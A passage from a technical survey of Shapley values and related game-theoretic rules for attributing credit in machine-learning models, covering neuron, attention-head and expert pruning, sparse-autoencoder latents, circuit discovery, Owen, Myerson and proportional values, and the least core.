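*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies Shapley values to the 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter outside S is fixed at its average output over a set of validation images, and v(S) is the network's accuracy without retraining.

The algorithm samples random orders and removes filters one at a time from the full network. To save computation, it stops removing filters once accuracy falls below a set floor and gives the remaining ones a contribution of zero for that order. It also uses *bandit sampling*, which keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-highest estimate, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this method needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary permutation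 sampling, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

A few filters were critical. Removing the ten with the highest scores reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 left it no better than chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

With early stopping, the scores mostly reflect what a filter adds to a nearly complete network. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, so a filter adds almost nothing to a coalition with fewer than about 90% of them. The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, so roughly nine tenths of its weight falls on networks that don't work. The scores are therefore closer to leave-one-out scores than the definition suggests, although up to about 1,700 other filters, including possible backups, may be missing when a filter's contribution is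 measured.

For four image classes, Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the filters with the highest class-specific Shapley values reduced the network's ability to recognise the class more than removing those chosen by leave-one-out. They also compared their method with *neuron conductance*, which extends integrated gradients to neurons. For the class "carousel", removing the top ten filters reduced accuracy to 20% when filters were ranked by Shapley value and to 64% when they were ranked by conductance. The tests used new images but removed filters in the same way as in the game used to compute the Shapley values, which favours the Shapley value.

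Negative scores can identify harmful filters. The smaller network, which classified gender from photographs, was right for only 54.7% of black women. After the researchers removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a demographically balanced dataset, accuracy for black women rose to 81.9% on held-out images. The researchers also removed the 16 filters that contributed most to an adversarial attack on Inception-v3. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%, and the network remained vulnerable to a new attack designed for the modified version.

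Scoring Inception-v3 took about 45 million forward passes and 21 hours on 100 machines. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) reuses early stopping and bandit sampling together to rank neurons in networks that learn one task after another.

### Scoring and pruning attention heads

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) ranked attention heads by a gradient score and removed them one by one, because trying every combination was impractical. The score measures how sensitive the model's loss is to a head, regardless of whether the head helps or harms.

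In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) looked for harmful attention heads. They fine-tuned XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples from XNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 15 languages, they defined the value v(S) of a set of heads S as the model's accuracy on 512 examples with only those heads switched on, minus its accuracy with all heads switched off. They then removed the heads whose Shapley values were negative with high confidence, between four and nine per language.

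| Heads removed | Average accuracy over 15 languages |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Same number at random | 70.1% |
| Same number by gradient score | 74.1% |
| Negative Shapley estimates | 75.2% |

The Shapley estimates beat the gradient score by about one percentage point on average, on test data not used for scoring. One head helped only with Swahili and harmed the other 14 languages, which an unsigned score would not show. Held and Yang stopped removing heads in each ordering once fewer than half remained, deliberately favouring larger coalitions, so their scores are not quite Shapley values and are closer to a semivalue that ignores smaller coalitions.

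Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, used Harsanyi dividends to study groups of heads in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), BERT-base (110 million) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion). For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded the position each head attended to most strongly. The value function v(S) is the joint entropy of these positions for the heads in S, so it measures how much they vary across the problems rather than how well the model performs. Bouchaffra reports that every group of three heads examined had a negative dividend, and concludes that the heads are redundant.

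The calculations don't support that conclusion. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads has a dividend of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The formula gives this number whenever all 500 problems produce different patterns in both heads, even if the heads are unrelated. The three-head dividends come from the same entropies and have the same weakness. The pair dividends also have the wrong sign. The paper's general formula makes a pair's dividend the joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which can't be positive, but the paper reverses the subtraction. Overlap with other heads therefore raises a head's score instead of lowering it.

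Bouchaffra then pruned GPT-2 using scores based only on single heads and pairs. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. When 12% or fewer of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. It was the only baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the game-based scores work better than simpler ones.

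### Scoring experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory, so developers want to delete the least useful ones. *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) warns that scoring experts separately can lead developers to discard some that seem negligible alone but are indispensable in combination.

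An analyst can make an expert absent by setting its output to zero, or by also removing it from the router's list. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) explains that in the second case, the router promotes a replacement expert and changes the weights of the others. The second case defines the relevant game for deletion, because it includes the replacement's contribution.

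Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, estimated experts' Shapley values by sampling coalitions. They stopped before coalitions became too small to give stable results, and used the router's probabilities to sample important coalitions more often. Removing a quarter of the experts from Qwen2-57B-A14B raised perplexity by 0.92 and kept over 96.4% of the model's average zero-shot accuracy.

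*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) records which combinations of experts the router selects on 25 examples of a task and treats each combination's frequency as its worth, which avoids running the model on different coalitions. The router always selects the same number of experts, so the method has to estimate the worth of smaller groups, and it scales each estimate according to which expert was removed. The same group can therefore have two different values, so there is no single game and the Shapley axioms don't apply. Zhang acknowledges that the scores are not exact Shapley values.

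The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models in the study. The EASY-EP method scores experts individually. The last column leaves out GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | Seven tasks, 20% removed | Seven tasks, 40% removed | Six tasks, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| Random | 50.4% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
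| How often the router selects the expert | 72.2% | 57.3% | 63.5% |
| EASY-EP | 82.4% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| SHAPE | 82.4% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

With 40% of the experts removed, SHAPE leads EASY-EP by 2.3 points, but by only 0.2 if GPQA-Diamond is excluded. SHAPE's pruned model scored nine points higher on GPQA-Diamond than the full model did, so that result is a weak basis for preferring SHAPE.

Routing records may also be poor evidence of what experts do. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) used three models to test four statistics, including how often the router selects an expert. At each of 200 token positions per test, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and then the lowest-ranked one. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. In one of the models, OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts from a single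 early or middle layer had little effect on the prediction.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of what to prune looks harmless. Zhang's random-pruning results suggest a limit to this argument, since permanently deleting a random 20% of the experts in Qwen3 lowered average accuracy by 32 points. A model can process one token without most of that token's experts in one layer, but it may still need those experts for other tokens.

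### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has three main inputs. The *query* and *key* determine which positions it attends to, and the *value* determines what information it takes from them. If these inputs are the players, there are only eight coalitions, so calculating exact Shapley values is practical. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses this game to help find *circuits*, small networks of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour.

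Players in a coalition S take their activations from the original prompt, and the others take theirs from a counterfactual prompt. The coalition's worth is how far the head's output then points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. If a head works only when its query, key and value all come from the original prompt, each gets a third of the credit. Patching them one at a time would credit each with the full effect.

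In GPT-2 Small, Name Mover heads got most of their credit from queries, while heads that help the model avoid repeating the wrong name got most of theirs from keys. The method also scores the connections, or *edges*, between components, without treating them as players. It multiplies each head's query, key and value scores by estimates of how much an earlier component contributes to that head's query, key and value, then adds the results.

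Saurez and colleagues compared the circuits found by Circuit Fingerprints with those from *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-IG, a version that uses integrated gradients. They tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B on up to three tasks each, for a total of 11 model-task combinations. They measured the distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, where 0 is best. It averaged 0.030 for EAP-IG, 0.046 for EAP and 0.061 for Circuit Fingerprints. EAP-IG had the smallest distance in every combination, tied with EAP in three. The researchers were mainly testing whether answers leave a recognisable direction in the model's activations, and did not aim to beat the other methods. They also didn't try replacing the Shapley weights with equal ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether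 the Shapley step helps.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations using a much larger set of features, called *latents*, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret a latent, so latents are attractive players.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to 32,768 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a separate classifier, or *probe*, to predict from the latents whether a film review is positive, and used the probe's output as the value function. They then changed latents inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

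For 116 frequently active latents, the size of the SHAP scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of these effects, depending on the probe, and the scores did not reliably predict the effects' direction. In a neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they describe the model correctly.

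The game explains the probe, and GPT-2 may use the same latents differently, so this result doesn't show that the Shapley value fails on latents. The scores identified the affected latents fairly well when the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, but did little better than chance when they deleted an emotional word. The choice of baseline partly explains the poor result for deletions. Most latents are usually inactive, so one that has just switched off is close to its average activation, and its score in a linear probe is therefore near zero.

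*MinShap* (2026) defines a game closer to the model's computation. It sets the latents outside the coalition S to zero, converts the remaining latents back into an ordinary activation, and runs the model from there. *MinShap* assumes that a latent that adds nothing to one coalition will usually add nothing to larger ones. Relying on this assumption would miss a latent that contributes only alongside another, as heart rate does in the patient game.

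The number of players is a serious obstacle. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders for all 26 layers of a model, with 425,984 latents in total. Its method can give a nonzero score only to latents that differ between the original and counterfactual inputs, which still leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 per example.

### Why circuit research mostly uses other methods

Circuit researchers usually want the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour, and choosing the components with the highest Shapley values doesn't necessarily find it. In the patient game, A and B have the highest Shapley values but are worth 10 together, while A and C are worth the full 16.

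*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC, an automated method from 2023, as repeatedly removing the edges whose removal has the smallest measured effect. In the patient game, this procedure would first remove A or B without lowering the value. The other temperature reading would then be essential because it has no backup, so the procedure would stop with a pair whose value is 16. Remeasuring after each removal solves the duplicate problem without averaging over coalitions, but the resulting circuit leaves out the backup.

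The other main reason is the amount of computation required. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that when every component is patched separately, the number of runs is proportional to the number of components times the number of examples. Gradient methods estimate all these effects at once. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while patching needs thousands of forward passes.

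| Method | Runs per prompt, 144 heads | Runs per prompt, 20,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 14,302 | about 2 million |
| Patching each component separately | 145 | 20,001 |
| Gradient approximation | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |

For latents, the difference in compute decides the choice of method. For the heads of a small model, 14,302 runs are feasible, so the choice should depend on *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves when patching disables everything outside it.

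The evidence on gradient methods is mixed. EAP-IG's circuits came within 0.05 of the full model's performance in all 11 of Saurez and colleagues' tests, which leaves little room for improvement. But *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with brackets, found in preliminary tests that EAP and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. It used full patching instead and required a faithfulness of 0.9. *RelP* (2025) replaces ordinary gradients with a rule for passing relevance backwards through the network, to approximate patching more closely with a similar amount of computation.

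Making an approximation more accurate can also remove its computational advantage. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) improved predictions of what happens when one expert replaces another by accounting for the experts the model selects afterwards. In its current form, the method takes more computation than making the replacements and measuring the results.

None of these results show how faithful circuits based on Shapley values would be. Neuron Shapley outperformed a gradient method, but the comparison was on image filters, and conductance took almost as much computation as the Shapley estimates. A fair test would compare Shapley scores with EAP-IG and repeated removal on the same language-model tasks. It would also need to check whether the behaviour persists when the circuit is removed, because a circuit can be fully faithful and still omit every backup component.

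Researchers often use a score that is quick to compute to choose candidate components, then confirm them by ablation. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes an automated research system that ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by Fisher information, a gradient-based measure of sensitivity. Setting the top-ranked head to zero reduced the model's accuracy at reporting another person's belief from 86% to 34%.

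The Shapley value could be useful at this second stage. Saurez and colleagues count 15 heads as critical to the name task in GPT-2 Small, and a game with 15 players has 32,768 coalitions, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. The analyst would have to decide whether to leave the other 129 heads working or disable them by patching. If they keep working, backup heads among them can hide the importance of the 15. If they are disabled, the scores describe only how the 15 heads work without the rest.

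## Which close relatives of the Shapley value have been tried?

The Shapley value distinguishes players only by their marginal contributions, even if the analyst knows that one causes another or that several belong together. In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) quote Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". Several related rules take some of that organisation into account.

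### Two families of efficient rules

Semivalues such as the Banzhaf value weight coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value and usually don't satisfy efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend two families that do satisfy efficiency.

The *Weber set* contains every allocation you can get by assigning probabilities to the joining orders and taking the weighted average of the divisions they produce. In the patient game, the six orders produce only four different divisions: (10, 0, 6), (0, 10, 6), (16, 0, 0) and (0, 16, 0). A Weber allocation can therefore give the Celsius reading anything from 0 to 16 points, but it always gives heart rate between 0 and 6.

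The *Harsanyi set* lets the members of each coalition split its dividend in any proportions, as long as no share is negative and the shares add up to the whole dividend. A fixed joining order is a special case in which the last member to join gets the whole dividend, so the Harsanyi set includes the whole Weber set. It also includes strange allocations. Suppose heart rate is given all of the two 6-point dividends it has with the temperature readings and none of the −6 that belongs to all three features. It then gets 12 points, although it never adds more than 6 to any coalition. If it is instead given none of the 6-point dividends and all of the −6, it gets −6 points, although it never lowers the score.

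Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, state that the Weber rules are the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. But a Harsanyi rule with fixed shares also satisfies all three. Ruling out these extremes requires one more condition, that no player gets a negative share if no player ever lowers a coalition's worth.

Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest designing new rules by choosing the order probabilities or dividend shares that best suit a particular purpose. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tried this with dividend shares. The rules in use mostly change the joining orders or the game.

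### Causes, groups and networks

The table shows how three kinds of outside knowledge change the scores in the patient game.

| Rule | What the analyst specifies | A (Celsius) | B (Fahrenheit) | C (heart rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Nothing | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | A comes before B | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Owen | A and B form a group | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Myerson | B is linked to A and to C | 5 | 8 | 3 |

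Kumar and colleagues discuss *asymmetric Shapley values* as a remedy for duplicate features. Frye and colleagues describe two versions. The *distal* version puts causes before their effects, as in the table, and so favours root causes. The *proximate* version puts effects first, which here gives (0, 12, 4). Features with no known causal relationship can still join in any order, so the analyst doesn't need a complete causal model.

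Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features in the orderings used to compute the values. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and it gets the credit for this when it comes first, so its higher asymmetric value doesn't show that the network relies on sex directly.

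A second experiment used simulated university admissions, in which about 63% of men and 37% of women were admitted. In one version, the gap arose only because more women applied to a more competitive department. In the other, men also received more recommendations, which the data did not record. With department placed before gender, gender scored close to zero in the first version and clearly more in the second. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender credit in both. The method is useful for auditing, but the analyst has to decide in advance that choice of department is a legitimate reason for the gap.

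The third experiment used one-second recordings of brain activity, divided into 178 time steps, from people who were or weren't having a seizure. With the steps in time order, the asymmetric Shapley values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten throughout. A seizure lasts for the whole recording, so the early steps score highly because they come first. The comparison also changed the value function along with the treatment of order, since the ordinary scores used the interventional value function and the asymmetric ones used the conditional one.

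In a more convincing test on the same recordings, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on the first t steps, for every t, and found that its accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores. An analyst could therefore use those totals to decide how much of a recording to collect, without retraining. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, calculates asymmetric values and causal Shapley values, which build causal knowledge into the value function. Both depend on the causal order that the user enters, and Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong order removes the benefit.

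The *Owen value* averages over all orders in which the members of each group join one after another. Grouping the two temperature readings leaves four orders in the patient game, and the average is (6.5, 6.5, 3). Temperature gets 13 points in total and heart rate gets 3, as they would if the model had only one temperature reading. The Owen value therefore solves the problem of duplicate features, provided the analyst recognises the duplicates. Grouping Celsius with heart rate instead would give (6.5, 5, 4.5).

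Groups also reduce the computation. With 64 players in eight groups of eight, an exact calculation needs at most 262,144 coalitions, because every group other than the player's own is either wholly present or wholly absent. In an image, the groups are usually regions of pixels, and smaller regions can sit inside larger ones. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, note that current SHAP software includes the Owen value, but argue that common ways of dividing an image produce inconsistent groups. They report that explanations based on their own division are more precise and faster to compute than those from other versions of SHAP. Their main change is to the groups, so this result is better evidence for choosing groups carefully than for using the Owen value.

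The *Myerson value*, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, suits players in a network. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains that players can cooperate only if a chain of links inside the coalition connects them. A coalition that splits into unconnected parts is worth the sum of the parts' separate values, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. If the Fahrenheit reading is linked to both Celsius and heart rate, but those two aren't linked to each other, then together they are worth only 10 + 0 = 10 instead of 16. Fahrenheit's score rises because it connects the other two, and the scores become (5, 8, 3).

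For a model that predicts the properties of molecules, the players can be atoms and the links can be chemical bonds. *GStarX* (2022), a study of explanations for such graph-based models, argues that the Myerson value is better than the Shapley value because it uses the graph. However, the Myerson value can credit an atom that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the output is 1 when two particular atoms are present and 0 otherwise, and those two are connected only through a third. The third atom is a null player in the original game, but the Myerson value gives each of the three atoms 1/3.

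*TN-SHAP-G* approximated Myerson values for small molecule graphs. On the three graphs small enough to check, the approximate and exact scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.965, where 1 means identical proportions. For a graph with 14 atoms, the approximation took 0.76 seconds after training, while the exact calculation took 169 seconds. These results show that the values are practical to compute, but they don't show that the values explain the model better.

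### From joining orders to a straight line

Features with numerical values don't have to switch from absent to present in one step. The *Aumann–Shapley* method, which economists use to divide shared costs, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x. Each input gets the part of the change in output that its own movement produces:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

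Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm that buys goods abroad. Its spending is quantity times price times the exchange rate. Quantity rises from 4 to 5, price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point gives a total of 130.5, far more than the actual rise. The Aumann–Shapley method attributes 8.6 to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

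The Shapley value with a fixed baseline gives the same three numbers. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree whenever the function is built from products in which no variable appears twice, plus separate functions of single variables. They also prove that, for these functions, no other method satisfies a short list of axioms. One of the axioms requires that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the scores unchanged.

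For other functions, the axioms allow more than one attribution. If the output is x₁²x₂ and both inputs move from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives each input 1/2, while the Aumann–Shapley method gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. Following the straight line between the two points, as Aumann–Shapley does, is like splitting each input into many tiny players that join in random order. A squared input then gets more credit because its tiny players also interact with one another.

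Integrated Gradients applies the Aumann–Shapley formula to neural networks. It approximates the formula's integral by averaging gradients at points along a line, so 50 points require 50 gradient calculations, however many inputs the model has. It doesn't work for decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps. The best evidence for this averaging is that EAP-IG outperformed EAP in Saurez and colleagues' circuit tests, but those tests compared it with using a single gradient, not with Shapley values.

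### Proportional shares

When two players produce a surplus by working together, the Shapley value splits it equally, while the *proportional value* splits it in proportion to what each player is worth alone. If the players are worth 10 and 30 alone and 60 together, the Shapley value gives them 20 and 40, and the proportional value gives them 15 and 45.

With more players, the proportional value is an average over joining orders with unequal probabilities:

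$$p(\pi)\propto\frac{1}{v(C_1)\,v(C_2)\cdots v(C_n)}$$

Here C₁ contains the first player in the order π, C₂ the first two, and so on. The most likely orders are those in which the early coalitions are worth little. Because the probabilities depend on the game, the rule isn't linear.

*Proportional marginal effects* (PME) use this rule to divide the variance of a model's output. A coalition's worth is the variance that remains when every feature outside the coalition is known. This reverses the usual game, in which a coalition's worth is the variance it explains. The two games have the same Shapley values but different proportional values.

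The earlier model, X₁ + X₂, ignores a third feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Each feature has a variance of 1, and X₂ is independent of the other two.

| Unknown features | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.19 |
| X₂ | 1 |
| X₃ | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.19 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 1 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 1 |
| All three | 2 |

The Shapley value averages over all six orders. X₃ adds 0.81 in the three orders where it joins after X₁ and nothing in the other three, so it gets 0.81/2 = 0.405. This is 20% of the total variance, which matches the formula ρ²/4. X₁ gets 30% and X₂ gets 50%.

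Under the proportional rule, the orders that start with X₃ get all the probability because X₃ alone is worth zero. Herin and colleagues justify this step by extending the rule continuously to coalitions with zero worth. In these orders, X₃ adds nothing, and X₁ and X₂ add 1 each, in either order. The PME are therefore 50% for X₁, 50% for X₂ and 0% for X₃ at any correlation below 1. The proof excludes features that others determine completely, such as the second temperature reading.

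The two rules also differ for correlated features that the model uses. In the model X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃, as the correlation between X₂ and X₃ approaches 1, their Shapley effects both approach 45%, while their PME approach 72% and 18%. PME therefore follow the model's coefficients more closely than Shapley effects, which reflect the information that the features share.

PME use the same coalition values as Shapley effects, so calculating both requires no extra runs of the model. But estimating PME from data can lose their main advantage. Herin and colleagues simulated 2,000 positions of a robot arm with four segments and divided the variance in the distance between its tip and its fixed shoulder among eight inputs. The first angle rotates the whole arm, which can't change the distance, so its exact PME is zero. Its estimated PME was 4.9%, higher than the estimates for two of the segment lengths.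 Herin and colleagues found it reassuring that no input scored zero, since all eight appear in the formula for the distance.

The likely cause is the estimation method, which compared rows with similar values of the other inputs. Small differences between those rows leave some variance, so an unused input never scores zero. In another simulation, the program could hold the other inputs exactly fixed, and the unused input did score zero. Herin and colleagues describe their testing as limited and call for more demanding studies.

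### Scores from a few coalitions

Proportional rules suit variance, which is never negative, but they can fail badly on single predictions. *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one feature alone changes the prediction by −3, another alone changes it by +2, and the two together change it by +1. Dividing the total in proportion to the separate effects gives +3 to the feature that lowers the prediction and −2 to the one that raises it.

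They prefer *equal-surplus* rules. One gives each player its stand-alone worth and divides whatever is left equally. Another does the same with leave-one-out scores.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone worth, plus an equal share of −4 | 8.67 | 8.67 | −1.33 |
| Leave-one-out, plus an equal share of 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 9.33 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The average equals the Shapley value here, as it does in every three-player game. It uses only the empty coalition, the single players, the coalitions missing one player and the full set. With three players, these are all the coalitions, but with more players the average ignores those of intermediate size. For n players it needs 2n + 2 coalitions, or 130 for 64 players, compared with up to 6,302 for 100 random orders.

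Equal division can give credit to null players, so Hiraki and colleagues proposed a modified rule, ESENSC_rev2. It gives zero to any player whose stand-alone and leave-one-out contributions are both zero, and divides the remainder among the others. This can also remove credit from a player that contributes. Suppose any two of three features are enough for the full 16 points, A and B are worth 10 each alone, and C is worth nothing alone. The Shapley values are (7, 7, 2), but ESENSC_rev2 gives (8, 8, 0).

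Hiraki and colleagues prove that five axioms uniquely determine ESENSC_rev2, except when there are three players. Two are efficiency and the null-player axiom. The third makes the gap between two players' scores depend only on how their contributions differ, as long as the same players have a nonzero stand-alone or leave-one-out contribution. The fourth makes each player's score the average of its two contributions whenever those averages already add up to the total. The fifth requires the scores to depend only on the 2n + 2 coalitions, which saves computation but is not a criterion for a good explanation.

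The fifth axiom also leaves ESENSC_rev2 undefined for some games. Suppose a language model needs two facts to answer a question, and the prompt contains each fact twice. No sentence is enough alone, and removing any one changes nothing, so all the contributions that ESENSC_rev2 uses are zero. The Shapley value still gives each sentence 1/4. Hiraki and colleagues expect such games to be extremely rare in real data, which is reasonable for numerical predictions but less so for prompts with repeated information.

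In their experiments, ESENSC_rev2 stayed close to exact SHAP scores. They explained a neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on Californian house prices, using eight features and up to eight added columns of random noise. Its average error was similar to that of permutation sampling, which used about ten times as many model calls, and clearly smaller than KernelSHAP's. But KernelSHAP was inaccurate even with eight features, which form only 256 coalitions, so the set-up may have put it at a disadvantage.

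The test is also narrow because it uses only one dataset. The added columns contain no information, so their true scores are probably small and easy to match. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the average error falls as columns are added. They timed the method on up to 512 features but could check its accuracy on at most 16.

### Counting minimal explanations

Power indices, which political scientists use to measure influence in voting, offer another way to assign credit. Some count only *minimal winning coalitions*, which would lose if any member left. Abductive explanations have the same structure, because each is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The count of explanations that Biradar and colleagues use as a score is the *Holler–Packel index*. They also use two others:

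- The *Deegan–Packel index* divides one point equally among the features in each explanation and adds up each feature's points.
- The *responsibility index* considers only the shortest explanation that contains the feature, and equals 1 divided by its length.

Suppose income guarantees a loan together with any one of three other features, while a large deposit guarantees one by itself. Income scores 3, 1.5 and 0.5 on the three indices, and the deposit scores 1 on each. The first two indices therefore rank income above the deposit, while the responsibility index ranks it below. Each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so we can't use the axioms to choose between them.

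These scores don't divide the model's output among the features. The Deegan–Packel scores, for instance, add up to the number of explanations. Even after rescaling, they differ from the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction. For the loan applicant with three explanations, the rescaled scores are 1/3 each for credit score and bank balance and 1/6 each for age and purpose. The Shapley values are 5/12 each for credit score and bank balance and 1/12 each for age and purpose.

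Biradar and colleagues report that their scores exposed biases in models built to fool SHAP and LIME. Those methods rely on a model's outputs for a sample of inputs, whereas an abductive explanation has to hold for every possible input. The drawback is that finding even one abductive explanation is computationally intractable for most common kinds of model.

### Do any of these rules explain models better?

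A fair comparison would keep the same value function, change only the rule, and check the scores against a known answer. Frye and colleagues' census experiment kept the value function the same, but nobody knows the correct score for sex. The admissions data and the model with an unused feature have known answers, but the researchers built those examples around the property that their rule guarantees. Hiraki and colleagues measured closeness to SHAP, which can show that a faster rule is a good substitute for SHAP but not that it is better.

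These rules are therefore easiest to justify when the analyst has a specific question that matches the rule. Asymmetric values can show what gender adds once department is known, and the Owen value can keep duplicate columns from reducing the credit given to other features. Running the model on changed inputs is a simpler way than either to find out whether it uses an input at all.

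## What does the core demand, and when does it disagree with the Shapley value?

The *core* is the set of efficient allocations that give every coalition at least as much credit as it is worth by itself. The Shapley value and its close relatives don't guarantee this. Economists use the core to predict which agreements will last, because a group that gets less than it could earn alone has a reason to leave.

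In the glove game, one player owns a right glove and two others each own a left glove. A matching pair sells for $12. The only core allocation gives all $12 to the owner of the right glove. If one left-glove owner got $1, the other two players would share $11, but they could earn $12 without that owner. Competition between the two left-glove owners therefore drives the price of a left glove to zero. The Shapley value gives each of them $2.

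### The least core of the patient game

For an allocation x, let x(S) be the total share of the players in S. The *excess* of S is v(S) − x(S), which is how much the allocation under-credits S. An efficient allocation is in the core if no coalition has a positive excess.

In the patient game, no allocation meets this condition. The Fahrenheit reading (B) is worth 10 points alone, so it must get at least 10. But the Celsius reading (A) and heart rate (C) are together worth all 16 points, so they must get all 16, which leaves nothing for B.

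The *least core* contains the efficient allocations that make the largest excess as small as possible. A linear program finds one:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)+\varepsilon\ \ge\ v(S)\ \text{ for every } S$$

Here S ranges over all coalitions except the empty set and the full set, which always have an excess of zero. The smallest possible ε is the *least-core value*, ε*. The core is empty exactly when ε* is positive.

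In the patient game, the excess of B alone is 10 − x_B, and the excess of A and C together is 16 − (16 − x_B) = x_B. These add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, and it equals 5 only if B gets 5 points. The same argument gives A 5 points, which leaves 6 for C. The least core therefore contains only (5, 5, 6), and ε* is 5.

| Coalition | Worth | Excess under Shapley, (6, 6, 4) | Excess under the least core, (5, 5, 6) |
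|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| AB | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| AC | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| BC | 16 | 6 | 5 |

The two rules differ in how they divide the 6 points that heart rate adds when the model also has a temperature reading. Both divide the 10 points for temperature equally between A and B. The other 6 points form a glove game, in which heart rate is the right glove and the temperature readings are the left gloves. The Shapley value gives 4 of these points to heart rate and 1 to each temperature reading, while the least core gives all 6 to heart rate.

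### Redundancy and convexity

The hand calculation works for any coalition S and the rest of the players, N∖S. Their excesses always add up to v(S) + v(N∖S) − v(N), so

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)-v(N)}{2}$$

The core is empty if two separate groups of players are worth less together than the sum of their worths. This happens with redundant players, such as features that carry the same information or training examples that teach a model the same thing.

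When S and the rest of the players both reach this bound, S gets the average of its stand-alone worth and its leave-one-out contribution. For B, that is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The least core has a constraint for every coalition, but a few extreme coalitions can determine a player's share.

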